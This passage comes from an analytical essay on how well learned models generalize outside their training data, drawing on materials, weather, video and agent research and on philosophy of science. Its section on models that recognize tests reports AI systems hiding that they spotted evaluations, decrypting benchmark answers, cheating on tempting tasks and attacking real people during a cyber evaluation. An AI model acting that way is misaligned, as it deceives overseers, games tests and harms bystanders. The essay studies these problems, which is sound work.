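|---|---|---|
| Linear formula on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear formula on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

After full fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance were harder to read from the network, while the masses were as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues attribute the decline to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, although the original training data had covered a wide range of masses.

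Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the networks that Internò and colleagues tested predicted the explosion well. When they used a linear formula on the unchanged network to estimate the energy, the result was off by 140% on average. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, but only because the network learned the energy during the test itself.

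The objection is partly right, because the unchanged orbit network clearly contained information about the force, though the information was rough. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, which is lower than Liu and colleagues found even in their ellipse-fitting network. Internò and colleagues extracted a formula with the 1/r² term that Newton's law requires, plus a term that does not belong there. They had also fitted their linear formula to the correct forces, so the fit shows that the information was available, but not that the network used it to predict orbits.

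The five strange formulas came from fine-tuning on 9,000 systems whose stars had different masses, so narrow data do not obviously explain them either. On Othello, though, the probe's scores depended heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data. Increasing each dataset from 10 to 500 examples lowered the transformer's score for respecting the state from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its score for distinguishing states from 0.36 to 0.85.

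A failed probe counts against the combination of a model and a fine-tuning method but does not show which of the two caused the failure, just as Duhem argued that a failed prediction does not show which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. The result for the combination is useful to someone who plans to fine-tune the model on a small dataset, but examining the unchanged network is a better way to find out what the original model represents.

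### Do larger models agree more?

Training a large model dozens of times is too expensive for most researchers, so nearly all the evidence about random seeds comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers fifty training runs of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, but the largest size has only 410 million parameters.

Larger models may be more likely to learn the same thing. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word probabilities differ between models trained from different random seeds. Early in training the models quickly became more alike, then moved sharply apart. Larger models slowly became more alike again, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed more reliably on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on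 rare words and words that carry content. These are averages, so models that agree closely by this measure could still differ on unusual inputs.

Zhao and colleagues also tested two released language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. To imitate separate training runs with less compute, they reset part of each model to random values 80 times and trained every copy further on news text, with multiple-choice questions making up 10% of the data. Copies of the smaller model split into two groups, one that learned to answer in the required format and one that almost never used it, but their overall training scores did not show this split. All copies of the larger model learned the format, but they split in the same way when the data contained fewer questions. The larger model needed fewer examples for consistent results, but the random seed still had an effect.

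Models from different teams can also learn similar representations. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the internal representations of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials similar to those in the training data, the models that predicted energies more accurately also had more similar representations. One could take this as evidence that good models converge on the truth.

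Results on unfamiliar inputs count against that reading. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the materials models large molecules unlike anything in most of their training data, nearly all performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. Models trained on the same data had resembled each other most on familiar materials, but on these molecules the closest matches were between models with the same design. Two models may therefore agree about an unfamiliar molecule only because both lack the same information.

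## How often do learned models fail outside their training regime?

Researchers can test a model on cases kept out of its training data and count its failures, which nobody has managed to do in the same way for scientific theories. The results vary widely. In one study of materials, accuracy stayed high in every test of a certain kind, while in a study of hurricanes none of 5,100 forecasts reached the strength of the real storm. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as outside the training regime.

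Suppose a model learns how far a car travels while braking, from tests on dry roads at 30 to 60 kilometres per hour. If the car slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs 5.0 metres to stop from 30 and 19.8 metres from 60. The true distance grows with the square of the speed, but the model has learned a straight line between them. Predicting the distance at 45 is interpolation, because 45 is within the tested range, and the line gives 12.4 metres instead of 11.2. Predicting it at 70 or 130 is extrapolation. The line is only 8% too low at 70, but at 130 it gives 55 metres instead of 93.

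A model's error outside its training data depends on how a new case differs from those data, as well as how much. On ice, the same car might need 78 metres to stop from 45 kilometres per hour, but the line still gives 12.4 metres. If the training data included no blue cars, a blue car would also be outside them, but its colour would not affect its stopping distance.

### Images and text

*Accuracy on the Line* compared how well many models classified familiar images and shifted ones, meaning images from a different source or setting. The tests included everyday objects, satellite pictures and photographs of wildlife. Models that did better on the familiar images nearly always did better on the shifted ones too. But every model can lose accuracy even when the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. For example, three models that score 80%, 90% and 95% on familiar images might each score 20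 points lower on shifted ones.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the tests contain no shift that would expose a model's reliance on features that stop working elsewhere. They disagree with the many researchers who took the pattern as a sign that models rarely rely on such features.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. If 95% of the training photographs follow this pattern, a model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time, while one that uses the animal's shape might be right 90% of the time. The background model would still score higher on new photographs with the same mix of backgrounds, even if they came from different cameras or countries. If only 5% of the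 new photographs followed the pattern, the background model would score 5% and the shape model would still score 90%.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a shift reveals this kind of reliance, and showed that the two accuracies are no longer linked when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still showed the link, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model will cope with a harmful shift. The researchers recommend looking for outside events that change circumstances, such as a pandemic.

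Averages can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the shifted data for groups of examples on which the usual pattern breaks down. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and found the examples that the models with the best results on familiar data tended to get wrong. Papernotes' summary of the work, *Aggregation Hides OOD Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, reports groups containing up to 75% of the shifted data and correlations as low as −0.92. Such a search will nearly always find some examples that good models get wrong, so a small group would mean little. Groups this large are harder to dismiss, especially as their members share recognisable features.

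Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and irrelevant features can also be enough to destroy the pattern. Large models raise another difficulty, because their pretraining data from the web may include images like the "shifted" ones. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, found that recent methods did well on test images that pretraining had covered, but that all of them struggled on the rest.

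### Leaving out a chemical element

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests of the same kind in materials science, reported in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. In each, they removed a group of materials from a database, such as everything containing magnesium, trained models on the rest and tested them on the removed group. The figures below are for predictions of formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements, in one large database.

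| Left out of training | Model | Tests with R² above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All materials containing one element | Graph neural network | 85% |
| All materials containing one element | Boosted decision trees | 68% |
| All materials with one type of crystal symmetry | Graph neural network | 100% |

The threshold, an R² of 0.95, is lenient for the neural network. It allows 5% of the variation to go unexplained, whereas the network left only 0.4% unexplained on randomly chosen materials (an R² of 0.996). Even so, the results are surprisingly good for models trained without any compounds of the missing element.

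The failures were mostly on nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine the R² was negative, meaning the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The neural network's predictions for hydrogen compounds were consistently too high but had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, so someone could still have used them to rank materials roughly.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the training data lacked similar materials. They used the network's internal representations to map the materials, and counted a test material as inside the training regime if enough training materials lay nearby. By this measure, 76% of the magnesium compounds were inside, although no training material contained magnesium. For oxygen, 87% of the compounds were outside. Predictions for these had an R² close to 0, while predictions for some of those inside had an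 R² above 0.9. Most of the 700 tests therefore measured interpolation.

How well a model handles elements missing from its training data depends on how it represents an element. The neural network and the decision trees received properties such as an element's place in the periodic table, which connect magnesium to its neighbours. A language model that treated each chemical symbol as a separate word did well on familiar materials but did worst on most of the missing elements. The orbit model that treated each position as a separate word had a similar weakness.

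More training data did not fix the hard cases. When Li and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free materials, the error on hydrogen compounds grew about fivefold, while the error on familiar materials fell. Newer models have trained on a wider range of chemistry, so some of these cases should now fall within their training range. But some materials models performed poorly on large molecules in Edamadaka and colleagues' 2025 comparison, which suggests that the problem remains.

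### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025) retrained the weather model FourCastNet on different selections of past weather. One version learned from all the data for 1979 to 2015. For another, the team removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this excluded nearly all hurricanes and typhoons of Category 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so the team trained a third version with a random quarter removed but the strong storms left in. They trained five copies of each version from different random seeds and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

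The two versions trained on strong storms predicted the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without them made 5,100 forecasts, starting about a day before each storm's pressure fell below the 988 hPa threshold. The forecast storms strengthened much more slowly near the threshold, and their typical pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, while the real storms fell below 970 hPa. None of the forecasts reached the lowest pressure observed. When started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version forecast that the storm would weaken.

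It forecast global weather and storm tracks about as well as the other versions did, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

The missing tropical storms mattered more than the range of pressures in the training data. The data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa from storms outside the tropics, but those storms get their energy in a different way and did not help the model. It could, however, learn from strong tropical storms in another ocean. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the Western Pacific only, the model still forecast that Category 5 storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 it did about as well as the version trained on everything.

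These results may seem to conflict with the 2026 hurricane season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks five days ahead up to 30% more accurately than the official American forecasts, based on figures up to 6 September. It only matched them on storm strength. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

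The two findings are compatible. DeepMind's training data included strong storms, so the season was a different kind of test. A storm's track also depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare even when the storm is.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap between track and strength in an earlier DeepMind model, FGN. It compares FGN with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a set of forecasts that together show the range of likely outcomes. FGN gave a higher probability than the ECMWF ensemble to the storm's actual positions for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak, and the ensemble's were closer to the actual ones. The 90% figure excludes 12 other storms that did not meet the study's tracking requirements.

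A model of rainfall did better on storms beyond its training data. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a model called StormGen on rainfall in southeast Texas, after removing the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of length and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 possible continuations of each removed storm from its first hours. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak intensity, and this share did not fall steadily as storms became more severe.

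But StormGen had an easier task. Tsao and colleagues instructed it to generate an extreme storm, while FourCastNet had to predict from the weather alone that a storm would become extreme. This result shows that a learned model can produce events beyond its training data, but not that it can predict when they will happen.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested models on naturally occurring weather records instead of removing data. They defined a record as weather more extreme than anything at the same place in the same month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 they found 162,751 records for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, counting each grid cell and time separately. Three AI models had larger errors on these records than ECMWF's physics-based model at nearly all forecast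 lengths, although most of them did better on ordinary weather. The AI models' errors increased with the margin over the old record, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

Two papers from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. The three models each gave a single forecast, and their training rewarded them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the record is 39. The average is also 39, so that is the best forecast under this training. On days that break the record, it is 2 degrees too low on average, and on days above 41 it is 3 degrees too low, even though the average is correct. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, so it is more likely to include an extreme. Errors that grow with the size of the record are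 therefore weak evidence of a problem with extrapolation.

Comparing ensembles avoids this difficulty. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a heat record in 2022 was hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. Each row gives the range across forecasts made from 12 hours to five days ahead.

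| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast |
|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39–45% |
| ECMWF physics-based, with a statistical correction | 9–16% |
| GenCast (AI) | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% |

A simple correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's disadvantage on this measure. The AI ensembles still gave better probabilities for records. Three days ahead, their scores were 21% and 24% better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble's, while the corrected ensemble's score was 14% better. Every system did worse when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% of station records entirely, and the physics-based one missed 62–63%.

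Even the number of heat records in 2022 is uncertain. Two standard reconstructions of that year's weather contained 622,799 and 795,818 records, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly did better when Wessel and colleagues used the reconstruction the models had last trained on, but lost much of their advantage with the other one.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and physics-based forecasts at different distances beyond a record, measured in units of the typical year-to-year variation in that month's extremes. For heat two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55–62% better two units beyond it. For wind ten days ahead, only one of the four still scored better at two units.

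WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 cases of heat went that far beyond the record. Most of the advantage came from avoiding false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the ensemble's.

A local record may also lie inside the training regime. A temperature of 40°C broke records in London in 2022, but the training data for a global model included many such days elsewhere. This is another reason a model might do well on local records and still fail on a hurricane stronger than any in its data.

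Physics World reported that two members of Zhang's team expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with extrapolation. The newer results for heat are evidence against this, but those for wind are mixed. Single AI forecasts still have weaknesses. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) tested six AI models 10 to 15 days ahead and found that they generally predicted fewer of the heat extremes that occurred than ECMWF's physics-based model did. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found that AI models underestimated the strength of two American cold spells much more than that of two heatwaves, possibly because the training data contained fewer comparable cold spells.

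Climate researchers can also test a model on the distant past. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) describes an ocean model trained on simulations and then tested on a simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago. The model reproduced the large-scale patterns and the seasons but was less accurate in the deep ocean. The test was fairly mild, because the conditions differed from those in training more in their pattern than in their extremes. Further training that lowered the model's ordinary error did not always improve its results on the ancient climate.

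### Video models and the laws of motion

A video generator learns to predict how a scene will change, so it may also have to learn how objects move. Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested whether such models do in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024). According to the survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), larger models became perfect within the range of their training videos but failed outside it and on new combinations of familiar elements. The survey calls this "case-based" generalization. For example, if a ball moved twice as fast as any in the training videos, a model that relied on similar cases might show it slowing to a familiar speed, while a model that had learned a law of motion could show it moving correctly.

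Video generators have improved greatly since 2024. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that objects in the videos generally fall and collide as they should, but that nothing in the models guarantees that those objects obey the laws of physics.

That alone does not tell us how often their predictions will fail, as the weather models show. In a strong hurricane, the inward push from the pressure difference has to balance the outward effects of the rotating wind:

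g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is the strength of gravity, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. If the wind is 60 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre, Z must rise there by about 7.7 metres per kilometre outwards. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this rule within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the model had been trained on strong storms. Only the version trained without strong storms made large errors in forecasting their strength.

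## How far does the record of science apply to learned models?

The FourCastNet model trained without strong hurricanes failed in much the same way as Newton's formula for kinetic energy. In both cases, people selected a function because it fitted the limited data they had, although other functions would have fitted those data equally well. Each function was then wrong outside the conditions the data covered.

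New conditions can therefore reveal differences between models, as new instruments did between theories. The telescope showed astronomers a full Venus, which Ptolemy's system did not allow. Sentences with two auxiliary verbs similarly distinguished small language models that had learned different rules for forming questions. More of the old data would not have separated the theories or the models. Physicists could not have found Helmholtz's constant k by measuring more closed circuits, and simple sentences, however many, do not determine which verb a model should move.

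But scientists usually compare a few rival theories that someone has written down, so they can calculate where two of them disagree and build an apparatus to test them there, as Ellis and Wooster did with radium E. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error and ends with one setting that nobody has described in words. Vafa and colleagues' orbit model had 109 million parameters. Even if each could take only two values, the number of possible settings would have about 33 million digits. Many of those settings compute the same function, but the engineers have no list of the other functions the network could have learned.

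An established theory has usually survived attempts to refute it, while a model may have been tested only on held-out data from the same source as its training data. But engineers can run experiments that historians can't, such as training the same model 80 times.

### Whose track record counts?

Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, asks when past failures are evidence against present beliefs. The evidence that refuted the phlogiston theory has no bearing on quantum mechanics, so the pessimist cannot argue from the content of old theories. The argument has to be about how reliable scientists are. Roush defines reliability as the probability that a claim q is true, given that someone believes it:

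reliability = P(q | someone believes q)

Roush accepts that people should match their confidence to their reliability. Suppose it rained on 60% of the days when a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. Someone who knows this and hears a forecast of 30% should put the chance at 60%. So if past scientists were unreliable, and present scientists are like them in the relevant ways, present scientists should be less confident.

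The pessimist still has to show that the two groups are alike. Roush borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a man who has jumped from a 60-storey building and is pleased with his progress as he passes the 40th floor. What we know about other falls overrides his good record so far. Roush argues that changes in method can override a bad record in the same way. For example, scientists once had to rule out rival theories one at a time, but since the early twentieth century they have had ways to exclude whole classes of theories without thinking of each one, such as Bell's inequality and Cornfield's bound on hidden causes. Roush uses this point against Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives.

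Roush puts the burden of proof on the pessimist, so a relevant difference in method is enough to block the pessimist's argument. This is reasonable, but a different method isn't necessarily a better one, and the same difference also blocks the optimist's argument. Training a network is so unlike the work of Newton or Einstein that we can't infer how often networks will fail from either the failures or the successes of past theories. The 16 out of 25 pairs of theories that were later told apart are therefore no guide to that rate. The logical points still apply, because they hold for anything fitted to data. Evidence can't distinguish two functions that agree on it, and a failed test counts against a whole group of assumptions.

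If confidence should match reliability, our confidence in a model should depend on how similar models have done under the same kind of change. Google DeepMind's model has a good record on hurricane tracks, but that record is little evidence of how it will do on storms stronger than any in its training data. Roush adds that we can judge a machine by knowing how it works. Engineers have little of this knowledge about large networks, but two theorems show what some capable systems must have learned.

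### What an agent needs to cope with interventions

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions under enough interventions must have learned a causal model. An agent here is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of an objective, including a program that labels images.

The two accounts of the habit and the disease show why. If everyone has to take up the habit, 80% of people get the disease in account A, where the habit causes it, and 50% in account B, where the habit is harmless. Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to buy a drug for each resident. A dose costs £40 and saves £100 if the resident gets the disease, so buying makes sense when the disease rate is above 40%. Now suppose a vaccine fully protects a share s of the population. The disease rate becomes

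- 0.8(1 − s) in account A
- 0.5(1 − s) in account B

The hospital should stop buying the drug when s passes 50% under account A, or 20% under account B. Someone who sees only the hospital's decisions can therefore infer the disease rate without the vaccine. If the hospital always decides correctly and stops buying at s, that rate must be 0.4/(1 − s).

Richens and Everitt generalize this reasoning to an agent that decides optimally after any mixture of simple interventions, each of which changes a variable without regard to the others. An observer can use the agent's decisions to reconstruct all the causal links and probabilities among the variables that affect its success. If the agent makes small errors, the reconstruction has small errors too. For example, if the hospital's decisions can be up to £5 per resident worse than the best ones, it might stop buying at any disease rate between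 35% and 45%. The observer could then estimate the true rate of 80% as anything from 71% to 91%. Weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

The proof assumes that the agent's decisions do not change the part of the world that determines its success. This excludes most robots, though Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. The proof also requires interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. The agent is allowed to know which intervention has taken place, and an agent that performs as well without knowing must have learned at least as much.

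The theorem does not imply that a model with a high training score has learned what causes what. Observations alone usually cannot show which of two variables causes the other, so a model trained only on observations is not guaranteed to predict the effects of interventions correctly, however well it fits. That guarantee requires further data or an assumption that happens to be right.

### What an agent needs to pursue long goals

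*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. The world model here gives the probability of each result that an action might have in each situation.

Suppose a robot's grip holds a cup with probability P. For its next 100 attempts, the robot is offered a choice between holding the cup at most k times and holding it more than k times. A capable robot chooses the likelier goal, so its choice changes when k is close to 100P. If it changes at k = 70, an observer can infer that P is about 0.7 without looking inside the robot.

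The theorem covers agents that can achieve any goal with up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. From such an agent's choices one can recover each probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals with 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals with 10,001 steps. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001 and goals have 101 steps, the error can be 0.0047, almost five times P. An agent can therefore be very capable and still have a poor model of rare events. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate results need not learn any of these probabilities.

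They tested the method on agents in a small simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. The proof shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but it doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. But *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can see even a rule for choosing actions as containing a world model.

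A more important assumption is that the probabilities never change. An agent that can pursue any goal in one environment may still fail when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues give the example of two quantities, X and Y, where X causes Y. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. It needs to know which causes the other only if someone intervenes on one of them. So this theorem gives little reason to expect an agent to succeed outside its training conditions, while the earlier one applies only to agents that already cope with many changes.

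### Two reporters with the same score

Even a system with an accurate world model may give answers that contradict that model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, described this problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Engineers train another part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They reward answers that match what they conclude from the video.

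Two different reporters can get the same training score. One outputs the system's own information about the diamond, while the other outputs what a human would believe after watching the video. Their answers match whenever the human would be right. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first reporter's output is that the diamond is gone, and the second's is that it is still there.

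These reporters are data-equivalent if the engineers label every training example correctly. If the engineers make mistakes, the second reporter matches their labels better. Suppose a trick fools them into mislabeling 50 of 10,000 examples. The first reporter, which reports the information in the system, scores 99.5%, and the second, which predicts human beliefs, scores 100%.

The engineers could stage some thefts and label them correctly. This would rule out a reporter that predicts what an ordinary viewer would believe, but not one that predicts what the engineers would believe given everything they know. That second reporter differs from one that reports what actually happened only on tricks the engineers cannot detect. Astronomers were in a better position because a telescope let them see whether Venus had a full phase.

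ARC considered several ways to favour the first reporter, such as rewarding simpler or faster ones, but found a possible counterexample to each. ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so these failures do not show that ordinary training usually produces the second reporter. Which reporter training produces depends on the system's inductive bias, which nobody can yet predict reliably.

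### Models that recognize tests

Unlike planets, language models may behave differently when someone tests them. The closest case in the historical record is the Phillips curve, because people changed their behaviour when they came to expect inflation.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news account, reports that in 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching American models.

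Models do not always say when they have recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in the institute's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%).

A model's score on a test can be meaningless if the model recognizes the test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Those correct answers didn't show that it could find the information by searching.

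The effect of test awareness on behaviour is harder to measure. Anthropic used readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity to check whether this awareness affected its choices, and found a connection in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this does not show how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

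*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added a line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative because it came from a couple of days' work, and these figures cover a single task.

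Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026), found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

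Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

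### Looking for disagreement

Scientists find decisive tests by comparing explicit theories. Engineers can do something similar by training several models on the same data and searching for inputs for which their outputs differ. This method worked in the experiments on forming questions.

The number of models matters. Suppose training produces one of two rules, and a share p of random seeds leads to the rarer one. The chance that m models all learn the same rule, so that the engineers see no disagreement, is

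pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ

| Share of seeds that lead to the rarer rule | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models | 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 82% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Training five models usually reveals an even split but probably won't reveal a rule that only one seed in ten produces. Even five training runs of a leading language model would be extremely expensive.

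Models may also agree only because they share a weakness. All five copies of FourCastNet trained without strong tropical storms made such storms too weak. Varying the models' design as well as their random seed should help, as it did with Liu and colleagues' orbit models, but even models with different designs can lack the same information. When models disagree, the engineers still need outside evidence to tell which is right, though they know where to look for it.

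### Intervening and looking inside

Interventions can separate explanations that observation alone cannot. Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told models and so learned whether a model's awareness of being tested mattered, or its belief about the test's purpose. They could not have learned this just from the gap between tests and real use. An intervention on an image classifier can be as simple as putting a cow on sand to see whether the model still recognizes it.

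It is hard to choose what to change. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires good decisions under interventions on every relevant variable, and nobody could test all of those interventions on a real hospital or ocean. Results for one version of a model may also not hold for the next. Fable 5.1 and 5.2, for example, responded differently.

Inspecting a model's internal representations can reveal knowledge that its answers do not show. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study in which researchers found a representation of the board inside a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for boards unlike any in training. This is stronger evidence than just reading the board from the network, because it shows that the network uses the representation. Results from the inductive bias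 probe were less favourable for other Othello networks, so the conclusion depends partly on the method.

Researchers usually have to know what they are looking for in a network. To find the Othello board, they trained a probe (a small model that reads a network's internal activity) on the correct boards. Richens and colleagues warn that this can make it unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the probe or spread between them. ARC's problem also returns if humans supply the correct answers, because the probe may learn to find what humans would believe. Richens and colleagues' method avoids both problems by using only the agent's choices, but it can miss knowledge that the agent has but doesn't act on.

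### Staying within the tested range

Engineers can also limit a model to conditions like those in which they have tested it. A narrow range of evidence was only a weak warning sign for scientific theories, but it shows where to be careful. On Li and colleagues' map of materials, for example, most oxygen compounds fell outside the training regime, and the network's predictions for them were almost useless.

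It is hard to know which differences matter. FourCastNet's training data included many examples of low pressure, but not the kind that would have helped it forecast hurricanes. Physicists in 1850 could not have known that gravity in the solar system was unusually weak. For a language model that recognizes tests, the difference between a test and real use may matter, so even a wide range of tests might not cover ordinary use. Developers can check this only by examining real use as well, as OpenAI has begun to do.

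A strict limit also rules out uses where the model would have worked. An engineer who refused to use Li and colleagues' network on any element missing from its training data would have avoided the bad predictions for hydrogen and fluorine, but would also have lost good ones for most other elements.
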